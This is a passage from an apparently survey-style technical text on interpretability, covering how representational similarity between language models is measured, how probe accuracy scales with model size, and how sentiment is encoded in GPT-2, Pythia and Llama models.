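This shows that agreement between models extends beyond broad differences of topic. It is consistent with the low agreement among near neighbours, because sentences that share a meaning or a context don't have to be close together in a model's hidden states.

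Wu and Khosla also compared the first model's distances between the original sentences with the second model's distances from each original sentence to altered versions of the others. Changing the logic, for example from "nobody" to "a person", cut agreement between the two sets of distances from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom hardly changed it. This is weak evidence that the models ignore such roles, because a sentence with its roles swapped may still lie far closer to its original than to any sentence about something else.

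Paraphrasing lowered agreement slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. But agreement was still 0.31 when both models received the same lists of invented words, so much of the shared geometry doesn't depend on meaning.

Gröger and colleagues found that agreement in local neighbourhoods grows as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla found that local agreement is weaker than overall agreement in a given pair of models. Both findings can be true. Suppose two weak models agree at 0.05 on nearby texts and 0.50 overall, and two strong models agree at 0.15 and 0.50. Only local agreement grows, but it is still weaker than overall agreement in both pairs.

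### Links and distances

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap compares only nearby items and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole set of items but, like neighbour overlap, ignores exact distances. It builds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all items into one network, and counts the links that the two trees share. In the six-sentence example, each tree has five links, and the trees share three of them: ac, df and the one that joins the topics.

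On the same kind of vision and language pairs, calibrated tree overlap grew with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. Next, You and colleagues discounted shared links whose lengths disagreed. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.39, neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. The discount necessarily lowers the scores, but it need not change how they grow with model size, and that growth flattened as the discount became stricter. They conclude that models converge on local and global structure, and much less on distance.

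Shi and colleagues replied to both papers in October. They prove that, if no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their data, such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, only slightly more than their 84–85% share of each tree. Tree overlap was therefore mostly nearest-neighbour overlap. The remaining links, which join clusters, matched between trees more often than expected by chance, but their agreement showed no established trend with model size.

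Their objection to the calibration is more technical. The pair of layers with the highest *chance* score sets the threshold for a best score, even if a different pair has the best *actual* score. The two large models, for example, scored 0.84 against a threshold of 0.80, which gave a calibrated score of 0.20. If the 0.84 came from layers whose own chance score was only 0.30, calibrating those layers alone would give 0.77.

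To see how much this matters, Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families, before and after calibrating the best score:

| Family | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

Pythia kept its trend because its raw scores grew faster than its threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. However, the OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 results are based on three sizes each. Calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum also still reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to their prediction.

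So whether models converge globally remains open, and preprocessing alone can reverse the result. For BLOOMZ at mid depth, normalising the hidden states differently changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92. This makes even the trend that survived calibration less certain.

Measured overlap also depends on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reported that the neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger sets. Shi and colleagues also found that, with ten neighbours, the median overlap fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. They attribute at least part of the fall to a change in what the test measures, because an image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of 16,384 than in a set of 256. Overlap stayed nearly stable when they increased the number of neighbours with the size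 of the set. The overlap between copies of Pythia 410M trained from different random starts hardly changed as the set grew, even with ten neighbours, which suggests that closely related language models agree at a much finer scale than a vision model and a language model do.

### Two sizes of one model family

Most of the dispute over the Platonic hypothesis concerns vision and language models, which have far less in common than two sizes of Gemma. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, layer by layer. They paired each entry with the entry in the other dictionary whose activity on the same text correlated with it most strongly, then compared the paired entries' directions with SVCCA and RSA. Bello and colleagues had instead compared entries with the same number.

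The middle layers of the 2B and 9B models matched best. The highest SVCCA score was 0.73, between layer 14 of 26 in the 2B model and layer 19 of 42 in the 9B model. Early layers scored about 0.35, and the 9B model's last tested layer averaged 0.37. Random pairings scored at most 0.034. RSA scores followed a similar pattern but peaked at only 0.22.

A high SVCCA score with a low RSA score means that the paired entries line up well after a linear transformation, but that the distances among entries in one model poorly predict those in the other. Which layers match best also depends on the measure. Correlation of activity gave a third ranking, with one of its highest values, 0.70, between layers near the end of both models.

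Son and colleagues' scores don't support their suggestion that researchers could build interpretability tools on the 2B model and deploy them unchanged on the 9B. The models have hidden states of different lengths, and a good match up to a linear transformation is a reason to fit that transformation before transferring the tools. Both models are also distilled, which may explain part of the match.

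Models from the same family don't always score high either. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 23 language models using CKA and found that models from the same family tended to be more alike. But the lowest score, 0.106, was between Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, and it rose only to 0.288 with a method that aligned the best-matching layers. Given how CKA weights variance, a few directions with very large variance in one of the two models could produce such a low score, but that is a guess. By contrast, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.919 between the distances between emotions in Llama 3.2 3B and those in its parent, Llama 3.1 8B.

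### Similar representations, different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* found that models' hidden states were more alike on problems that few models solved than on problems that most solved. Its main comparison covers 14 models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that ten or more solved. If similar hidden states meant similar reasoning, models should be most alike on the problems they solve.

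The CKA scores are suspect because each group has only about 200 problems while the hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and chance raises CKA under those conditions. The finding that hard problems score higher than easy ones is more credible, because neighbour overlap, which has a low chance score, showed the same order (0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones). The difference was clear for science and truthfulness, negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The proposed explanation for the reversal is that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but the study didn't test this.

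Similarity also seemed to drop sharply partway through the models. The study split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Such a drop would make it harder to transfer findings about late layers. However, the same study reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the size of the drop needs to be replicated.

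The researchers then tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers would be correct reached 66% accuracy on other models, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions these probes used changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that every model had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set of 224 problems. The models evidently didn't need those directions for most of their answers. They may have kept the same information elsewhere, and a direction can predict whether an answer will be correct without helping the model choose it.

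Similarity scores cannot show whether two models use a representation in the same way, because the scores do not depend on what later layers do. Suppose a small and a large model represent sentiment identically at layer 12, each along a single direction, but only the large model's later layers use that direction. CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap for these representations would all be perfect, yet removing the direction would change only the large model's output.

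## How much a probe can read at each model size

Two models can score 0.99 on CKA, a measure of how similar their representations are overall, and still differ completely on sentiment. Researchers studying one property therefore train a probe for it, and they can train a new probe on each model size in a family to see where the property is easier to read. But a probe's score also depends on its design and the test data, so a higher score at a larger size is weak evidence about the models until researchers rule out other explanations.

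### Choosing a token, a layer and a classifier

A simple probe needs one hidden state per text, so researchers must choose a token and a layer. They usually choose the last token, because attention can bring it information from all the earlier tokens. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses the last token of each sentence, generally a punctuation mark, from either one layer or all layers joined end to end. Other probes average over the tokens or learn how much weight to give each position.

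Most probes are logistic regressions. They estimate the probability that a text with hidden state $h$ is a positive example as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. A difference-of-means probe skips this fitting and scores each text by $\theta\cdot h$, where $\theta=\mu_1-\mu_0$ is the average hidden state of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. This leaves little room for overfitting, but $\theta$ may point partly along an unrelated property that varies a lot, such as topic, which logistic regression can correct for. A small neural network can also detect properties that no single direction separates, but the network itself may compute the property from simpler information in the hidden state.

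*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that, for true and false statements, replacing a linear probe with a network of 256 hidden units changed the AUROC by only −0.001 on average over 13 models. The choice of layer mattered more. In Qwen2.5, the best layer was 64–80% of the way through the model at every size, and reading the last layer instead lowered the AUROC by 0.018 to 0.085. Reading only the last token worked best with 100 labels, but learned weights over the last 64 positions worked better with 10,000.

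### Ruling out shortcuts

The words in a text may be enough to predict its label. Without using a language model, Wu and Wei trained a classifier on only the words and word pairs in 14 public safety datasets. Its AUROC was at least 0.70 on all of them and close to 1 on some. An untrained network is another useful baseline. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), a classifier perfectly recovered a number's remainder after division by 8 from a network with random weights. The numbers were written in base 8, where that remainder is the last digit.

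Minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, remove many of these shortcuts. In one pair from Wu and Wei's dataset of facts, Bruce Darnell served in either the "United States Army" (true) or the "United States Marine Corps" (false). The false answer is always the true answer for someone else, so the answer by itself shouldn't reveal the label. But for statements about given names, a classifier with access to only the text still reached 0.85, presumably because the person's full name contains the right answer.

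Minimal pairs can also reveal information that an ordinary probe misses. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested whether a probe at the end of a maths question could read the last digit of a number in it. An ordinary probe was right 12–27% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The researchers then made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted the ten copies' average hidden state from the hidden state of each. This removed what the copies had in common, and a probe could then read the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three models, even on questions it had not trained on.

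A control task tests whether a probe is memorising words. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed label, then train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, it may just be recognising words. Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a weaker check, because it leaves no rule to memorise. Li and Kim (2026) used shuffled labels in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, and also tested their probes at the token just before each grammatical error. The probes found nothing there, as they should.

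If researchers try every layer and report the best test score, that score is partly due to luck. Held-out layer selection avoids this by using separate examples to choose the layer and to score it. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found that picking the best layer on the test data would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019. They also probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so that deeper models didn't get more chances at a high score.

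A comparison between model sizes can still depend on how researchers summarise results across layers. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) compared probes for a writer's language proficiency on 4B and 8B Qwen models. The 8B model did better at its best layer, but the 4B model did better on average across all layers. The 4B model's higher average was due to one type of probe that performed badly, and without that probe the 8B model's average was higher by only 0.002.

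Some studies that report size trends use hardly any of these safeguards. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, trained probes to tell sentiment, arithmetic and factual prompts apart, which can probably be done from the words alone. They report a consistent improvement with model size, but accuracy fell from 67% for the smallest of their three GPT-2 models to 60% for the middle one, then rose to 73% for the largest.

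### Two laws for probe error

Wu and Wei's study is by far the largest test of how probes improve with model size. They built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million labelled training examples and 36,000 test examples. The first covers the truth of short statements, and its training and test sets have no relations, such as place of birth, in common. The other five cover agreement with a user's false claim, breaches of a stated content policy, harmful requests, harmful requests hidden inside jailbreak prompts, and harmful requests hidden inside documents that an AI agent reads.

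The experiment used probes trained on 20 base models, meaning models without later training as assistants. Seven were Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, and the rest came from Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3. Each model had probes trained at ten training-set sizes, from 32 to a million labels, with three random draws at each size.

Two probe designs were compared. The last-token probe reads one layer at one token and has 3,584 weights on Qwen2.5 7B. CC++, which comes from an Anthropic system for blocking jailbreaks, reads every layer at every token, smooths the token scores and takes the highest. It has 100,352 weights on the same model.

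Their measure is the probe error, $E=1-\mathrm{AUROC}$, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labels, the CC++ error on truth fell from 0.18 on Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.056 on 72B. The seven sizes lie close to a power law:

$$E(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha},\qquad A=0.15,\quad \alpha=0.22$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or about 0.86. Wu and Wei treat $E(N)$ as a floor, the lowest error that a probe on a model of that size can reach however many labels it gets.

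The second law describes how the error approaches that floor as the number of labels $D$ grows:

$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\bigl(0.5-E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt{N}},\qquad B=3{,}400$$

With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. When $D=B/\sqrt{N}$, the fraction is one half, so the error is halfway between 0.5 and the floor. Larger models therefore need fewer labels to reach this point, and their floor is also lower. The square root only approximates the data. When Wu and Wei fitted the halfway point separately for each model, it fell from about 8,200 labels at 0.5B to 240 at 72B. The fall was not steady, as the 7B model needed twice as many labels as the 3B.

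The last-token probe improves more gradually, so its label law replaces the fraction with

$$\frac{B^g}{B^g+(D\sqrt{N})^g}$$

where $g=0.61$ and $B$ is about 300. It does better than CC++ when labels are scarce. With a million labels CC++ leads, by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B. The simpler probe thus shows a steeper improvement with size. Larger models seem to gather more of the relevant information at the single place that the last-token probe reads, while in small models more of it is spread over other layers and tokens.

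### The laws applied to a 7B model

Qwen2.5 7B has 7.62 billion parameters, and the square root of 7.62 is 2.76. Its predicted floor is $0.15\times 7.62^{-0.22}$, or about 0.096. With 1,000 labels, the second law gives

$$0.096+0.404\times\frac{3400}{3400+2760}\approx 0.32$$

The same calculation gives 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. The second figure is only 0.005 above the floor, so another tenfold increase in labels would hardly help.

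The laws predict that the 7B model will reach an error of 0.20 with about 3,600 labels and 0.15 with about 8,000, but it needed 6,200 and 16,000. It never quite reached 0.10, even with a million labels. Over all 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 size and label count, the typical deviation from the law was 0.030 and the largest was 0.115. The laws match the general shape of the curve fairly well, but their estimates of how many labels to collect can be off by a factor of two.

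### Differences between families

The constants vary a great deal, as these results for CC++ on truth show:

| Family | Sizes probed | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size | $B$ | Labels to get half-way at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B–9B | 0.76 | 404 | 140 |
| Gemma 4 | E2B–31B | 0.79 | 1,252 | 440 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B–72B | 0.86 | 3,427 | 1,200 |
| OLMo 3 | 7B–32B | 0.89 | 2,848 | 1,000 |
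| Ministral 3 | 3B–14B | 0.93 | 1,449 | 510 |

Some of the variation in slope may be noise, because OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 cover narrow size ranges. When Wu and Wei refitted the first law to each pair of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, $\alpha$ ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. It stabilised only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. Comparing just two neighbouring sizes can therefore give even the wrong direction for the difference.

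Ministral 3's shallow slope might also come from its pruning and distillation, which may have left the small models with some of their parent model's readability. This is a guess, but Ministral 3's last-token slope was even shallower, and it was lower than the slope of every Qwen2.5 run with a similar range of sizes.

$\alpha$ also varied by task, ranging on Qwen2.5 from 0.16 for policy breaches to 0.41 for harmful requests. Still, the error fell as models got larger in all 30 combinations of task and model family, with both probe designs.

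### Predicting the next size

Wu and Wei also fitted the laws to the three or more smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. With the largest number of labels, 72% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% within 0.05. A tolerance of 0.02 is generous, because many of the errors are below 0.1 and neighbouring sizes differ little anyway. But the laws also did better than assuming that the next model would have the same error as the one before it. Their predictions were within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for that assumption.

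The law's advantage was greater when predicting for much larger models. Using the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted the errors of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when assuming no change from the 3B. Predictions were less accurate when labels were limited. For the next size up, only 47% were within 0.02 over the whole range from 32 labels to a million.

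### Better representations or more weights?

A last-token probe has 896 weights on Qwen2.5 0.5B and 8,192 on Qwen2.5 72B. CC++ has about 21,500 on the smaller model and 655,000 on the larger. Larger models may score higher only because the probe has more weights.

That can't be the whole explanation, because probe error also falls during pretraining, while a model's width and depth stay fixed. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes on OLMo 3 7B at several points during its pretraining. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the finished base model. The number of layers is not the main cause of the trend either. In the study's three pairs of models with the same depth but different sizes, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, the larger model's CC++ error was about 30% lower on average, as the first law predicts.

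Width is much harder to rule out, because wider models nearly always have more parameters. Across families, width predicted CC++ error about as well as parameter count did, and it predicted truth error slightly better. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B have the same width, and their last-token probes needed almost the same number of labels, 65 and 63, to get halfway to the floor. The saving in labels may therefore come more from width than from parameter count, though one pair is weak evidence. Probes on untrained models of every size would help settle this, as would control tasks, which Wu and Wei did not run.

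### When the rise is smooth and when it has a threshold

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports a very different pattern. Each prompt gave six names, each with its own task, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. A probe on a fixed middle layer had to read that name's task from the last token. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Probe accuracy stayed near or below that level throughout training for Pythia 160M and 410M, but ended between 65% and 71% for the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models.

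Pythia models are trained on the same data, and the 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers, so neither data nor depth can explain the gap between them. It is less clear whether the gap marks a true threshold, because Pythia has no size between 410M and 1B, and a steep but smooth rise would look the same. Measuring accuracy can also make a gradual change look sudden, because a prediction counts as correct only when the correct task outscores every alternative.

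Too few labels can also produce a false threshold. Wu and Wei's fitted half-way points imply that, with 1,000 labels, a CC++ truth probe would have an AUROC of about 0.54 on Qwen2.5 0.5B and 0.86 on the 72B. With a million labels, the measured values were 0.82 and 0.94, so a researcher with only 1,000 might wrongly conclude that the small model doesn't represent truth at all. Superposition is another possible cause. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under superposition, a linear probe can fail to read a property that has its own direction in the hidden state.

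The plateau above 1B may be partly due to the fixed layer. When Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the experiment with separate code and chose the layer on held-out data, the probe on Pythia 1.4B reached 97%, which would leave larger models almost no room to improve.

For some properties, how much a probe can read hardly changes with model size. Acharya and colleagues trained probes for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, on 16 models from 0.6B to 14B parameters. They probed both the word's own tokens in a sentence with no question and the last token of a prompt with a question about the word. Their baseline was the best predictor that used only simple features of the word, such as its length. All scores below are accuracy above that baseline.

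Probes could read a word's first, last and most frequent letters at the word itself in every model, and their scores did not reliably rise with model size. About 70% of this information was already in the token embedding table, before the first layer. At the end of the question, scores did rise with model size, but only in the second half of the network. Probes for the last letter scored 0.26 at the end of the question and 0.31 at the word in the smallest model, compared with 0.43 and 0.34 in the 14B model. Larger models either do extra computation when the question requires it or put the same information into a form that is easier to read.

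The baseline changed some conclusions. For example, probes seemed able to count how often a letter occurs in a word, but only 2 of the 16 models beat the baseline, because longer words tend to have higher counts. After the researchers removed this shortcut and two others from the examples, 14 models beat the baseline.

Grammar seems to become readable gradually as models grow. Li and Kim trained difference-of-means probes on 25 models and tested each on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Probes succeeded on 13% of the contrasts for Pythia 14M, at least 40% for every larger model, and 94% for Qwen3 14B. So a property that a model can store with each word may be readable at any size, while one that it must work out from a whole sentence may become readable gradually. The clearest sign of a threshold comes from a task that requires the model to keep several new facts separate, but this is only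 one task in one model family.

### What a readable property leaves open

A probe may read information that a model's later layers do not use. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained syntax probes on 32 models and found that the probes' accuracy did not predict which models would prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. A probe for a computed answer may also be reading the inputs instead of the result. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* found that even an irrelevant number or colour word in a question could be read at the last token.

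Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe was often right when the model's own answer was wrong. This can happen even if no information is lost on the way to the output. In their example, a model always scores answer A at 0, and scores answer B at −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always picks A, so it is wrong whenever B is correct, but the right answer can still be worked out from B's score. In a direct test on Pythia 1.4B's errors at the end of training, a probe on the final hidden state did no better than one given only the model's scores for the possible answers.

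When the probe disagreed with the model's answer, the researchers also pushed the hidden state towards the probe's answer and ran the remaining layers. In the fully trained Pythia 1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while an equally strong push in a random direction corrected 21. The later layers therefore respond to the probe's direction, although the unaltered model may rely on a different one.

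Information can also affect a model's output when a probe cannot read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded and what affects the output in image models that count objects. For language models, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, a vector steered the output even though a small neural probe and two other decoding methods all failed to read the answer.

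## Sentiment: what is encoded at each size

Researchers have studied sentiment in models of several sizes, both by training probes and by altering the models as they run. Sentiment is therefore a good property for checking whether models use the information a probe can read.

### One unit out of 4,096

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design that carries one hidden state forward as it reads, to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the network's 4,096 hidden units, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and one unit stood out. A cut-off on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly,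 against 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

The unit also affected the text the network generated. Holding it at 1 produced favourable reviews, and holding it at −1 produced unfavourable ones. Some of the unfavourable reviews still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. As the network processed a review, the unit's value rose and fell with the sentiment of each passage.

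The network did less well outside its domain. On Yelp reviews of businesses, using about 10,000 times as many labels raised its accuracy by little more than one point, to 95.22%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 95.64%. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network, trained on product reviews, had learned little about hospitality or location.

A transformer is less likely to encode sentiment in a single coordinate. The recurrent network's gates act on each unit separately, which may favour one unit per property, but nothing similar singles out the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream. Researchers therefore look for a direction in the residual stream that represents sentiment.

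### Five ways to find a direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for one in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8B parameters. Their prompts followed a template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". From the hidden states at the adjective, they computed a direction in five ways:

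- the difference of means between positive and negative adjectives;
- the line between two clusters that an algorithm (k-means) found without labels;
- the first principal component, along which the states vary most, also without labels;
- the weights of a logistic regression;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until changing the hidden state along it has the largest effect on the model's next word.

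In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the sentiment directions found by any two of the five methods had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. All five methods used the same few dozen adjectives, so their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend much on the method, but it could still depend on the choice of adjectives.

The causal test was directional patching. Take a positive text with hidden state $h$, a matching negative text with hidden state $h_{\text{other}}$, and a sentiment direction $d$ of length 1. The patched state is

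$$h' = h + \bigl((h_{\text{other}} - h)\cdot d\bigr)\,d$$

so only the component along $d$ changes. In Pythia 1.4B, the DAS direction flipped every prediction on template sentences with new adjectives. On phrases from real film reviews, in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), it flipped 53.5%. The other four directions flipped 73–86% on the template but only 12–17% on SST, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

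DAS had an advantage because it was the only method that optimised for an effect on the output. Even its 53.5% comes from the best layer, on phrases the model had classified correctly. Still, the gap shows that a direction can separate positive from negative words very well while capturing only part of what the model uses. The SST figure fell to 49% when DAS could use two dimensions and 39% when it could use three, so the extra dimensions probably fitted the template.

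### Sentiment at the commas

Tigges and colleagues also removed the sentiment direction found by DAS from Pythia 2.8B, using SST reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing it at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full drop. Commas carry no sentiment themselves, so the sentiment information there must have come from earlier words.

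Short stories about two people gave a similar result. In one, John hates parties and avoids them, Mary loves parties and joins them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model has to complete "John feels very" with "excited" or "nervous". The researchers replaced what attention reads at certain tokens with what it reads from a story with the opposite preferences. Doing this for the phrases before the commas reduced the model's preference for the right word by 38%, and doing it for only the commas reduced it by 37%. In a version with full stops and irrelevant sentences after each preference, the full stops mattered more as the irrelevant text got longer. With 22 irrelevant tokens, they had 1.15 times the effect of the phrases, up from 0.29 times with none.

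### Differences between GPT-2 and Pythia sizes

Clusters fitted to adjectives also sorted unseen adjectives and verbs by sentiment almost perfectly in most layers of all four GPT-2 sizes. Accuracy was lower for adverbs, which were tested in sentences about how a traveller walked. GPT-2 small reached 79% at layer 4 of 12, while GPT-2 medium was at 47% at layer 4 but reached 84% at layer 8 of 24. Both models therefore did well about a third of the way through their layers. Every score is a multiple of 1/38, which suggests that the test used only 38 sentences.

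GPT-2 small could complete the film template, but Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could complete the two-person stories. GPT-2 small already gathered some sentiment at the second "movie" in the template. Tigges and colleagues associate this with larger models, but they studied different tasks at the two sizes, so their results can't show that it increases with size.

### Binary sentiment and finer emotions in Llama

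Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, probed every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Llama 3.1 8B with 12 kinds of classifier. They tried six ways of turning a text's hidden states into one vector: the last token; the average over tokens; the maximum of each coordinate; the minimum of each coordinate; the average, maximum and minimum joined end to end; and a weighted average that favours tokens with larger values.

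Three of the four datasets, including a version of SST, contain film reviews labelled positive or negative. The fourth has six labels: joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise. The table compares the probes with prompting the model for the sentiment.

| Accuracy | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, asking the model | 72.1% | 77.6% | 93.4% |
| SST, best last-token probe | 93.5% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
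| SST, best probe of any kind | 94.5% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| Six emotions, best last-token probe | 68.3% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| Six emotions, best probe of any kind | 78.8% | 82.2% | 86.9% |

Between 1B and 8B, the model's own answers improved by 21 points and the best SST probe by less than two. The small model's hidden states evidently contain nearly as much about whether a review is favourable, but the model makes poor use of it when asked. (The probes did have thousands of labelled examples to learn from. Showing the 1B model a few examples in the prompt made its answers worse.)

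Probes that use the last token's vector classify film sentiment best near the middle layers: layer 8 of 16 in the 1B model, 13 of 28 in the 3B, and 11 to 14 of 32 in the 8B. The choice of layer matters less with other vectors. On SST, for example, the 8B model's top score came from layer 3, but layer 14 got only about one fewer sentence right out of 1,821.

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that representations improve with size. For the six emotions, this depends on how the representations are read, because the last-token score hardly changes with size. The 8B model's best score came from the three joined vectors at layer 0, where the model has barely begun to combine words, so that probe may largely be detecting emotional vocabulary. It also had 12,288 inputs, twice as many as the same probe design on the 1B model. The three models are also not independent, because Meta made the two smaller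 ones by pruning the 8B.

### A peak in dimensionality

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, connect the depth at which sentiment becomes readable to a change in geometry. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer, roughly the number of independent ways in which hidden states vary around a typical text. If the states near a point fill $d$ dimensions evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. Doubling the number of neighbours from $k$ to $2k$ then multiplies the distance by $2^{1/d}$, so

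$$d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

where $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ratio of 1.41 means two dimensions, and a ratio of 1.035 means about 20.

The five models studied had about 7B parameters and 4,096 coordinates per hidden state. The intrinsic dimension of these states was only in the tens, and its peak mostly fell between layers 7 and 20 of 32. Untrained models had no such peak. A linear sentiment classifier for IMDB reviews, applied to the last token's hidden state, approached its highest accuracy within the peak and stayed there in later layers, even after the dimension fell. In Meta's OPT-6.7B, the peak came later, at layers 17 to 23, and accuracy again levelled off within it, so the link isn't just due to depth. The peak may simply mark where a model has finished combining the words into a representation of the whole passage.

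The peak gets higher with model size but doesn't appear to move much. Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B had similar profiles, and the height increased far more from 2.8B to 6.9B than from 6.9B to 12B. Cheng and colleagues repeated their probes for grammar and coherence on the 2.8B and 12B models and found the same pattern. They didn't repeat the sentiment classifier, so we can only infer that sentiment becomes readable at a similar depth in all three models.

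### Family resemblance or inheritance?

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* compares how models arrange 21 emotions. Each emotion's vector is the average last-token hidden state over short passages about someone who feels it, minus the average over all emotions. The study compared five instruction-tuned models by RSA over the 210 pairs of emotions. Of the ten model pairs, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest correlation, at 0.919. The other nine averaged about 0.82, and the lowest was 0.742.

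The study interprets the high value as a distinctive trait of the model family that persists across sizes, and describes the two Llamas as trained at different times on different data. But Meta derived the 3B model from the 8B, so the 3B could have inherited the 8B's arrangement of emotions.

The instruction-tuned 3B model correlated about as strongly with the 8B (0.919) as with its own base version (0.918), whose weights it inherited. This is some evidence for inheritance, but two separately trained models of one family might also reach 0.92, and the 3B and 8B were the study's only pair of sizes from one family. If the separately trained Pythia sizes also resembled one another more than they resembled other models, inheritance couldn't explain their resemblance.

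Much of the agreement between all the models may come from valence, the difference between pleasant and unpleasant. Apart from "neutral" and "reflective", the list contains 8 pleasant emotions and 11 unpleasant ones. If two models placed every pair of emotions with the same valence closer together than any pair with opposite valences, but otherwise ordered the pairs at random, their correlation would still be about 0.75, roughly the lowest value in the study. The two Llamas probably share finer distinctions as well, but they agree on these less closely than their overall correlation of 0.919 would suggest.

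The result also depends on the extraction method. When the study's emotion vectors came from text that the models generated, changing settings such as the layer, token and sampling method gave almost unrelated arrangements even within the same model, with correlations of 0.02 for Mistral 7B and 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Words, attitudes or topics

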